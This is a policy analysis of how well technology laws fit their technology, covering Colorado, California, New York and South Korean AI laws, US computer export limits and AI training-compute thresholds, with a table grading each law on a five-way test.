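The Biden administration issued its rule on worldwide chip exports in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule put countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy American AI chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could buy practically none. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Officials argued that the rule would have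 burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by putting them in the second group. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, had criticized the rule from the start. Neither the officials nor Nvidia objected mainly because chips had changed since January.

Officials could issue both rules quickly because they did not need Congress's approval, but the next president could revoke them quickly for the same reason.

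### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on AI in 2024. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Bill for an Act Concerning Consumer Protections*, legislators began considering the bill on 10 April and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May, 37 days later. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) targeted "algorithmic discrimination", where the use of an AI system unlawfully disadvantages people because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Companies that made or used "high-risk" systems, which influence decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing, had to take reasonable care to prevent this. They also had to assess each system's impact and report discrimination to the state's attorney general.

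Polis signed the law "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024), and hoped that industry and legislators would fine-tune it before it began to apply on 1 February 2026. They tried and failed in the regular session of 2025. Polis then put the law on the agenda of a special session in August, which he had called mainly to close a budget gap. Over 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence the main bill, according to an Axios Denver analysis cited in Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*.

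On a Sunday night, Colorado negotiators reached a tentative deal to change the state's AI law, but it fell apart the next day. They disagreed mainly over how far companies should be liable when their AI discriminates, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025). Legislators agreed only to delay the law until 30 June 2026, and Governor Polis signed the delay on 28 August 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated*.

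In 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the attorney general agreed not to enforce the Act until the court ruled on xAI's request, and that the court's order also covered any law that replaced the Act that session. On 14 May, less than seven weeks before the Act was due to apply, Polis signed a replacement. Robert Rodriguez, the senator behind both laws, told CBS News that the first had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps "a little bit ahead" of his time (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

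The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. The remaining rules mostly require companies to inform people. A company that uses AI to "materially influence" a decision about someone's job, home, loan, insurance, schooling, health care or public benefits must give notice. If the decision goes against that person, the company has 30 days to explain the AI's role. The person can ask for wrong data to be corrected and for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, he must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation he considers fixable before going to court.

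Colorado's new law is clearer than the EU AI Act about who is responsible when a small firm sorts job applications with a general-purpose chatbot. The firm has the duties towards applicants, and the chatbot's maker must supply documentation only if it marketed, configured or licensed the product for such decisions. But the person who reconsiders a rejection must have enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output". A firm using a large language model will rarely have that information, and a maker that never sold the chatbot for hiring does not have to provide it. This requirement therefore seems to suit older scoring software better than the systems that firms increasingly use.

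In late 2026 the law was still due to apply on 1 January 2027. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the same day, which could leave firms no time to read them. Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objected that such a promise is not binding.

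The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. California covers only systems that substantially replace human judgement, so its rules don't apply if a person who understands the output reviews it and has the authority to overrule it. Colorado also covers tools that guide or assist human judgement. If most employers keep a recruiter involved, as seems likely, California's rules will not cover most hiring software.

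### Safety laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the companies that build the most advanced models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Legislators introduced SB 53 as a narrower bill in January 2025 and added most of its safety rules that summer. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

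Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from using models internally. The law protects employees who raise concerns. It still fit the technology on the day it took effect (answer (e)), partly because each company describes its own safety practices and can update them as its models change. This makes the law slow to go out of date, but it also means that the state sets few standards of its own.

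New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and legislators agreed to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the changes on 27 March 2026. They lowered the penalties and replaced a test based on the cost of training compute with one based on revenue of $500 million, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

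New York's law is similar but not identical to California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Polk describes two levels of duties for developers of frontier models, with the heavier ones for the largest companies. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. New York also has a better way of keeping its law up to date. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules. In California, a state department can only recommend changes to the law's definitions each year.

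New York needs staff to use its delegated power. The office announced its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By mid-November it had opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

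### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into its AI Basic Act and passed it on 26 December 2024. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, about 20 months after the first of those bills was proposed. An earlier bill had died when the previous Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

Under South Korea's law, companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and label its output, including deepfakes. Makers of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in hiring, loans, health care and energy supply, must manage risks and provide human oversight. Makers of the largest models, which the government identifies by training compute, have additional safety duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000.

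The ministry in charge said it would not impose fines for at least a year, to give companies time to adapt. The Act still took legal effect in January 2026, and its rules on chatbots and synthetic media fitted the products on sale, so it falls under answer (e). Its list of high-impact uses raises the same doubts about general-purpose agents as the EU's list, but companies have little reason to take these questions to court yet because of the grace period.

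### Attempts to override the states

Republicans in Congress have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported another attempt that November. That attempt also failed, and in December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order criticized Colorado's 2024 Act as an example of such laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order left the state laws in place.

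Later proposals would override state laws in exchange for federal rules. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would override state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. In November, New York and Colorado were still preparing to apply their laws in January. If Congress passes either draft, some of these laws could end within months of taking effect, even if they still suit the technology.

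### Whether speed bought a better fit

The quickly made rules that took effect suited the technology of the time, but so did the EU's chapter on general-purpose models. The main benefit of speed was earlier coverage, since China's measures applied two years before that chapter did. Officials wrote or rewrote the well-suited rules after ChatGPT appeared, except for China's deep synthesis rule, which they finished just before and had to add to within months.

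The quickest laws, those of California, New York and China, mostly regulate companies that build or offer AI models. The EU, Colorado and South Korea also took on the hardest subject, the use of AI in hiring, lending and similar decisions, where regulation affects far more companies. All three put off the date when those companies could face penalties. The EU postponed its high-risk rules, Colorado delayed and then rewrote its Act, and South Korea suspended fines. Colorado passed its first law in 37 days, but legislators skipped the argument over liability in 2024 and then took two years to settle it.

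No one ever had to comply with Colorado's first Act or the chip export rule, so the five-way test cannot classify either. Counting them as obsolete would attribute to technological change what elections, lobbying and lawsuits caused. Leaving them out could make the remaining laws look better than they should, because politicians may find it easier to withdraw a rule that is already out of date.

There is little sign of that here. Colorado's first Act comes closest, since Rodriguez himself thought it premature, but the law that replaced it covers nearly the same decisions and the same kinds of software. Companies had objected to the cost of the duties and to the liability. The chip rule is harder to judge because it rested on a forecast of how much computing power other countries would need, and officials abandoned it before anyone could compare that forecast with what those countries bought.

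## Legal limits set in computing power

When a law sets a numerical limit, anyone can check whether technology has passed it. American export controls on computers set a limit on computing power that officials kept having to raise, and several AI laws now set one too.

### Export limits on computers

The United States requires a licence to sell powerful computers to certain countries, because computers that forecast the weather can also help design nuclear weapons. In the 1990s officials rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from its specifications. Sellers needed a licence for any computer rated above the limit.

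In 1992, the Commerce Department defined a high-performance computer as one above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress. In 1997, the department's export office, BXA, told Congress that "many if not most PCs" had passed that figure. By January 2002, the government had revised the limit seven times, according to the General Accounting Office's *Export Controls* (2002).

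| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| In force in 1993 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The first two rows give the government's definition of a supercomputer. In 1996 officials sorted countries into four tiers, and the later rows give the limits for the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Israel.

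The limit rose 974-fold in eight years, from 195 to 190,000, doubling about every 9.7 months. BXA told Congress that chips doubled in capability every 18 months. At that rate, the limit would have risen only 40-fold. It rose faster partly because it was catching up from a 1993 level that was already out of date. Officials also changed their policy to allow for bigger machines. They based the 28,000 limit on computers with eight processors and the 190,000 limit on computers with 32, so most of the increase between those two came from counting more chips per machine.

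### How Congress slowed the revisions

In November 1997, after American computers turned up in a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Congress wrote its own threshold into the annual defence act. Companies had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If any reviewing department objected within ten days, the company needed a licence. The president could raise the threshold, but the new level took effect only six months after he sent Congress a report justifying it.

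BXA opposed the provision. It expected laptops to reach 2,000 MTOPS within a year and said the limit might soon cover "high performance video games". Its forecast of chip speeds was roughly right. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists two single processors, from Motorola and AMD, that had passed 2,000 MTOPS by October 1999. Apple used the Motorola chip in its Power Mac and showed the computer surrounded by tanks in a television advertisement.

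Because of the waiting period, officials were already replacing each notification level around the time it began to apply:

- President Clinton proposed 6,500 MTOPS in July 1999, and it took effect in January 2000. On 1 February he announced 12,500.
- That level took effect on 14 August 2000. On 30 August he notified Congress of a rise to 28,000.
- The 28,000 level took effect on 28 February 2001, according to *High Performance Computers*, a chapter of a Commerce Department report. Clinton had already sent Congress his case for 85,000 on 19 January.

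By then, Congress had cut the wait to 60 days, so the 85,000 level took effect on 20 March, according to the department notice *High Performance Computer Export*. The 28,000 level had been in force for 20 days.

The Commerce Department put the 1997 provision into its regulations on 3 February 1998. On the five-way test, the provision rates (c) for that date because technology had already overtaken its limit. Stanford University researchers hired by the government to study the controls had concluded in 1995 that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control. The evidence for that conclusion was weaker than officials implied. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticises the researchers for offering no supporting data, and GAO's own inquiries suggested that third-tier countries could not easily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions. But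 the chips that BXA described in 1997 already ran at 1,300 MTOPS, so an ordinary computer with two of them would have been over the limit or close to it.

### Linked computers

The limits applied to individual machines, but a buyer could connect many small computers with a fast network and split a calculation among them. Sellers needed no licence for the parts. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had used readily available components to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit was 28,000. It includes a photograph of one at a research centre in India, a third-tier country.

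The limits still had some use despite clusters. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster is harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software people must schedule the work and move the data by hand. In October 2001 the Defense Department concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance machine. The State Department disagreed and thought clusters had made the controls unworkable.

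Government experts and computer companies told GAO in 2000 that the unit itself, MTOPS, was an "outdated and invalid" way to decide which computers needed a licence. The rating depended almost entirely on the processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. Specialists at a 1997 meeting found that machines' real performance differed from their ratings by up to a factor of two, and they expected the gap to widen.

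### Machines that did not arrive

Officials could also raise a limit too far. In December 2001 President Bush's administration justified raising the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS by telling Congress that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, rated at nearly 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available in early 2002. It named ten companies that would make them.

GAO contacted the ten companies and found that only one, Unisys, was producing such a server by May 2002. The others planned to start in 2003 or later, or not at all, because there was little software for such powerful machines and little demand. No such servers shipped in the first three months of 2002. American exporters had little need for the change. In 2001 they applied for only 16 licences for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and the government approved 15.

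The forecast had come from the industry. A coalition of computer companies had asked for a higher limit in August 2001, and Commerce officials told GAO that the department had not formally studied foreign supply because the companies had made their case informally. According to Defense Department figures, computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could handle 98% of its military computing. The other countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls, were still using a limit of 28,000 MTOPS.

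GAO concluded that the decision was premature. Commerce replied that it had consulted the other departments and studied the world market, but it did not give GAO the study. Because a limit set for the machines on sale today will be too low in a year, officials had to guess how powerful next year's machines would be, and they based their guess on the sales plans of companies that wanted a higher limit.

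### Replacing the unit

The Commerce Department told GAO in July 2002 that it could not drop MTOPS without a new statute. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217–207 against repealing the 1997 provision. The government changed the unit without a repeal, by persuading the other Wassenaar countries to adopt a new one in December 2005. It reported this to Congress in February 2006 and put the new unit into American regulations on 24 April, more than ten years after the Stanford study questioned the old unit and more than five years after GAO's judgment.

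*Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BXA's new name), gives the reasons. MTOPS counted the short, low-precision operations that cheap chips perform for sound and video, which could double a machine's apparent scientific power. It also underrated vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and which the military valued most.

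The new formula counts only high-precision operations, in trillions per second, and multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The limit was 0.75, which a machine with vector processors reached at 0.83 trillion operations per second and any other machine reached at 2.5 trillion.

While making the change, officials found a 500-MTOPS figure from the mid-1990s that they had repeatedly forgotten to update. Another limit, part of the anti-terrorism controls, was still 6 MTOPS, roughly the performance of a 1985 Intel 386 chip. They kept this limit but converted it into the new unit. They have raised the main limit since then, including in 2016, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*.

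The 1997 provision is still a (c) at its second check, in February 2003. The president had raised the threshold above the level of almost any computer on sale, but Congress had tied the controls to a unit that the government's own experts had rejected.

### Training compute in AI laws

MTOPS rated a machine's speed, whereas the AI laws count the total operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or ten trillion trillion. President Biden's executive order used a threshold of 10^26, and so do California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and South Korea's rules.

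A developer can estimate the total number of operations from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. For language models, the total is also about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models.

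Regulators chose this measure for several reasons. More computation has generally produced more capable models, and a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but it can test for dangerous abilities only once the model exists. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms without a separate exemption. Nobody has found a better single number. Officials trying to replace MTOPS had the same trouble, because every alternative was hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

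Training compute is a less objective measure than it looks, because outsiders mostly have to trust what the company reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that neither the EU nor the Biden administration set up an independent way to verify reported figures or find unreported runs. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores, and these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average in trials. A model that Epoch AI estimates at 10^25 operations could easily be above or below the EU's threshold.

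### How many models exceed the thresholds

In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 publicly known models, from 12 developers, that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and it could not rule out 22 more. Only four of the 33 had been announced by December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The count had grown eightfold in about 18 months.

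Two of the 33 were above 10^26. xAI's Grok-3 was at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was at 1.5 × 10^26, though Epoch AI calls the Opus 4 estimate speculative and thinks the true figure could be below 10^26.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 notable models above 10^26 floating-point operations by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 (with a plausible range of 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030. These figures exclude models that companies never announce and count a model and its later refinements as one model.

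Epoch AI assumes that the largest training run will keep growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate it doubles about every five and a half months, faster than officials raised the MTOPS limit, and a threshold ten times higher is reached only 18 months later. The historical gap was a little longer, at 23 months, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to that of Grok-3, the first known model above 10^26, in February 2025.

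The EU threshold gets answer (c) for August 2025, when the duties on general-purpose models began to apply. The Act's extra duties are meant for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. By then, however, the largest known training run used 46 times the threshold, and the models above the threshold included Inflection-2 and the original GPT-4, which were no longer near the frontier. Officials thought the 2,000-MTOPS limit obsolete for a similar reason, since it covered every supercomputer but also much else. A more lenient grader could say that the EU rule still fitted, because it covered the leading models and including some weaker ones did little harm.

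California's threshold is rated (e), "it fitted", for January 2026 because few known models had passed it. The choice of 10^26 explains most of the difference. No known model had reached that figure when Biden signed his order in October 2023, which left room for growth. Grok-3 came out a month after President Trump revoked the order, but xAI would have been training it while the reporting duty was in force.

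### Capable models below the line

Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computation. In trials, Epoch AI hid the true compute of several models and estimated it from their test scores. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, but its scores suggested 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. DeepSeek-V2 took 10^24 FLOP but scored like a model trained with 4.6 times as much. These estimates are rough, but both overestimates are consistent with more efficient training.

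Developers can also add computation when people use the model. A model can reason at length before it answers, or produce many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that none of the legal thresholds counts this computation. It suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may need only 10^24 in one that uses more computation to answer. A company pays for training once but pays for the extra reasoning with every answer. This expense would deter a company serving millions of people much more than it would deter one well-funded user with a single dangerous question.

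The third method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. The preamble to the EU Act says that computation spent on generating synthetic training data counts towards the total, but this adds little. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating a trillion tokens with a 400-billion-parameter model would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, 8% of the EU threshold. The much larger amount of computation used to train the stronger model does not count. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by also covering some models distilled from one above its own threshold.

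The ways around AI training thresholds resemble the computer clusters of the 1990s. Export limits then applied to the rating of a single machine, but buyers linked several together. The AI thresholds count the computation used to train one model, but a developer can also draw on computation used for another model or done after training.

The EU AI Act allows exceptions to its computing threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its capabilities and number of users. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose such a risk. The threshold therefore determines whether the Commission or the company has to make a case, and the rules can still cover a dangerous model below it if the Commission notices.

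### Whether to raise the EU threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by delegated act as technology develops. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three, so the wait is similar to the one Congress imposed on presidents. The Act contains no formula for updating the figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it at regular intervals.

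The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. *Beyond Training*, published in September, still gives the threshold as 10^25.

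The threshold matters more now than when it began to apply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the makers of models with systemic risk up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Each older or weaker model above the threshold also adds to the supervisory work of the Commission's small AI Office.

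People who want to raise the threshold and people who want to keep it tend to disagree about its purpose. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models has to rise as those models are trained with more computing power. But if the aim is to pick out models that can do serious harm, there is a good argument for keeping the threshold where it is or even lowering it, because algorithms have improved since 2023 and 10^25 FLOP can now produce a more capable model.

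American defense officials told GAO that they based the limit of 190,000 MTOPS on which computers were on sale and what they thought they could control, not on what an adversary could do with such a machine. In 2001, the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons had concluded that even computers of 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help Chinese weapons designers. The computers were no safer when the limit rose, but officials thought they could no longer stop people from buying them.

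That reasoning applies only partly to AI. An export ban fails if the buyer can get the same computer elsewhere, but the EU threshold only triggers safety duties, which companies can still carry out no matter how common such models become. The main objection to a low threshold in Europe is the cost to companies and regulators. Raising it to 10^26 FLOP would reduce that cost for a while. But if the largest training runs have kept growing as Epoch AI assumed, they will be close to 10^28 FLOP by early 2027, and the new threshold would be even further below them than the current one was in August 2025.

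## How often the laws missed, and why

The table lists the laws described so far that have begun to apply. Large laws get several rows because their parts aged differently. In the five-way test, (a) means the law left out the main new form of the technology, (b) that it targeted something that had vanished or never spread, (c) that it relied on an outdated number, (d) that only a court or regulator could settle what it covered, and (e) that it fitted the technology.

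A dash under "response lag" means the rule covers a long-established industry, several technologies at once, or a product that never caught on. For rules on AI models, the lag starts with ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Starting with GPT-3 would add about two and a half years to the lag.

| Law or part | Applied from | Response lag | Proposal to application | Result on that date | Five years later |
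|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US email privacy law | 1987 | 7 years | 27 months | (e) | (e) |
| British embryo law | 1991 | 11 years | 20 months | (e) | (e) |
| US digital tape law | 1992 | 5 years | 15 months | (b) | (a), (b) |
| US telephone network leasing | 1996 | – | 10 months | (d) | (d) |
| US long-distance entry | 1996 | – | 10 months | (e) | (e) |
| US open video systems | 1996 | – | 10 months | (b) | (b) |
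| US split between telecommunications and information | 1996 | 6 years | 10 months | (e) | (d) |
| US section 230 | 1996 | 16 years | 6 months | (e) | (e) |
| US computer export threshold | 1998 | – | under a year | (c) | (c) |
| US copyright safe harbours | 1998 | 9 years | 15 months | (e) | (e) |
| British cloning ban | 2001 | none, the law came first | 13 days | (e) | (e) |
| EU GMO directive | 2002 | 8 years | 4 years 8 months | (e) | (e) |
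| EU crypto money-laundering rules | 2020 | 11 years | 3 years 6 months | (a) | (e) |
| MiCA, single-currency stablecoins | 2024 | 10 years | 3 years 9 months | (e) | not due |
| MiCA, asset-referenced tokens | 2024 | – | 3 years 9 months | (b) | not due |
| MiCA, exchanges | 2024 | 16 years | 4 years 3 months | (e) | not due |
| MiCA, limits of the exceptions | 2024 | 7 years | 4 years 3 months | (d) | not due |
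| AI: China, deep synthesis | 2023 | 5 years | 1 year | (e) | not due |
| AI: China, generative AI | 2023 | 8 months | 4 months | (e) | not due |
| AI: US reporting duty | 2024 | 14 months | no public draft | (e) | revoked |
| AI: EU, original bans | 2025 | – | 3 years 9 months | (e) | not due |
| AI: EU, general-purpose models | 2025 | 2 years 8 months | 4 years 3 months | (e) | not due |
| AI: EU, compute threshold | 2025 | 2 years 8 months | 1 year 8 months | (c) | not due |
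| AI: EU, models used internally | 2025 | 2 years 8 months | 4 years 3 months | (d) | not due |
| AI: California, SB 53 | 2026 | 3 years 1 month | 1 year | (e) | not due |
| AI: South Korea | 2026 | 3 years 2 months | 20 months | (e) | not due |
| AI: EU, transparency | 2026 | 3 years 8 months | 5 years 3 months | (e) | not due |
| AI: EU, bans on fake nudes | 2026 | 7 years | 1 year | (e) | not due |

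The time for the EU compute threshold is counted from December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the AI Act. The British cloning ban is marked (e) because it covered every way of making a cloned embryo, although nobody could yet clone a baby. The table leaves out laws whose duties have not begun or never began, and a few used only for comparison, such as England's rules on gene-edited plants.

### The count

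Of the 17 older rows, ten fitted on the first day, five missed and two were unclear. The pacing problem clearly explains only two of the misses, the computer export threshold and the crypto money-laundering rules, where technology or its market had overtaken the text. The other three, on digital tape, open video systems and asset-referenced tokens, are all (b). They came from bad forecasts, which faster legislation would not have corrected.

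The AI rules look better. Nine of the 11 rows fit, one missed (the EU compute threshold) and one is unclear. But their record is short, and the EU has postponed its high-risk rules. If those had begun in August 2026, it would have been unclear whether they fit general-purpose agents.

Thirteen rows are old enough for a second check. Misses among them fell from four to three because the EU closed the gap in its money-laundering rules. Only one part that fitted at first, the split between telecommunications and information, no longer fitted at its second check.

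Five years is a short time for a statute, though. Of the eight provisions in this group that fitted the technology on their first day, five later stopped fitting it. The telecommunications split fitted for about four years, the British definition of an embryo for less than six, the long-distance rules and the GMO exemption for about ten each, and the 180-day email rule for 17. In this sample, more provisions became obsolete later than were obsolete when they took effect.

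### How little ten laws can settle

Rows from the same law are not independent, because the same people wrote them at the same time. If each law is counted once, there are ten older laws. Three missed (digital tape, the computer threshold and the money-laundering rules), and two partly missed (the Telecommunications Act and MiCA). Counting each partial miss as half gives four misses in ten.

Even if these ten laws were a random draw from all technology laws, the true miss rate could be far from 40%. A sample of ten would contain exactly four misses about 15% of the time if the true rate were 25%, and about 11% of the time if it were 60%.

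Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. One common version, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.4 and n = 10, the centre is 0.43 and the margin 0.26, so the interval runs from about 17% to 69%. Treating both mixed laws as fits gives 11% to 60%, and treating both as misses gives 24% to 76%. To get the margin down to ten percentage points, someone would have to grade about 90 laws.

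### Why the sample is biased

The interval also assumes that these laws are a random sample, which they are not. People write about a law when it fails or when they are fighting over it. The clearest example is Favaretto Salvador's review, which found its 62 works by searching for the word "obsolete". Few people write about a law that fits its technology and attracts little interest, so the sample probably overstates how often laws miss.

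Other biases make misses look rarer than they are. Famous successes such as section 230 also attract writers, and a bill that politicians abandon because it is already out of date is never assessed. These biases are probably smaller than the ones that make misses look more common, but nobody has measured them.

To sample the laws fairly, researchers could choose a country and a period, list every law about a technology that had reached the market in the previous 20 years, and draw a hundred at random. They would have to decide in advance how to count laws with several parts and laws that never applied. Ideally, one person would use sales figures to establish which systems people were using on the date each law began to apply, and another would compare those systems with the law's text without knowing its reputation.

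A starting list of AI laws exists. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) republishes a count from the AI Index, an annual statistical report. For older technologies, someone would have to compile the list from the statute books.

### Earlier attempts to measure the lag

*Regulatory lags for New Technology*, a set of notes from June 2013 posted on the forum LessWrong, found little existing data. Most research concerned price regulation in industries such as insurance. The notes therefore estimate the lag in three cases: about 30 years for computer hacking, more than six for self-driving cars and more than five for high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second.

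These figures depend heavily on the starting date. According to the notes, high-frequency trading became possible in 1998 but stayed marginal until 2005, so the lag by 2013 was 15 years if counted from 1998 and eight if counted from 2005. Two of the three figures are minimums, because regulators had not finished responding.

Wedd (2026) made a more formal attempt in *Quantifying the Governance Lag*, from Failure-First, a research project on AI failures. The proposed index adds up three intervals: from the first documentation of a failure to a voluntary framework, from the framework to a law, and from the law to enforcement. Because the intervals are consecutive, the index equals the time from first documentation to enforcement.

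Failure-First applied the index to ten events and warned that conclusions about average lags would need at least 30. A larger version, Failure-First's *How long does it take for a government to respond*, has 90 events, but only nine had reached enforcement. Their median lag was 2,032 days, or about five and a half years. This leaves out the other 81, some of which may take much longer. For prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an AI system, the smaller version gives about 1,421 days until the first framework, while the larger one gives 136.

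Wedd concludes that AI's lag is much longer than that of other dangerous industries, but the comparison is uneven. In his aviation example, regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX about four and a half months after its first fatal crash, using powers they already had. Where new legislation was necessary, he puts the lag at about seven years for drug safety and 82 months for finance, both longer than the AI median of about 67 months.

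All of these datasets record how long governments took to respond, but not whether the response fitted the technology. As the cryptocurrency laws showed, the length of the delay is a poor guide to how well a law fits.

### Testing the explanations

Long drafting does not seem to explain the misses. The median time from proposal to application was 15 months for the five older laws that missed and about 17 months for the ten that fitted. The slowest older law, the GMO directive, fitted for a decade.

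Drafting time can also help, as it did with the AI Act. *GDPR lessons for AI Regulatory Policymaking* reports that Dragoș Tudorache, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, told Reuters in early 2023 that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. By the end of that year, negotiators had agreed on a chapter about it.

Naming a technique is a better explanation, though it mainly explains why laws stop fitting later. Four of the five laws that missed named a particular product or kind of business, but so did about half of those that fitted. Among the laws old enough to judge, all three narrow ones that fitted at first later stopped fitting, compared with two of the five broad ones. These numbers are very small, and knowing that a law failed makes it easier to classify it as narrow.

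Only a law that contains a fixed number can get (c). Whether it does seems to depend on how much room the drafters left, which is the main difference between the EU's compute threshold and California's.

*Future-Proofing Law* (Chander, 2017) describes five American states that legalised pavement delivery robots in 2017 after lobbying by Starship, whose robots weighed about 40 pounds. Most of the states set a weight limit of 80 pounds, which shut out a competitor's heavier robots. Virginia set its limit at 50 pounds. One Wisconsin legislator apparently arrived at 80 pounds by doubling the weight of Starship's robot.

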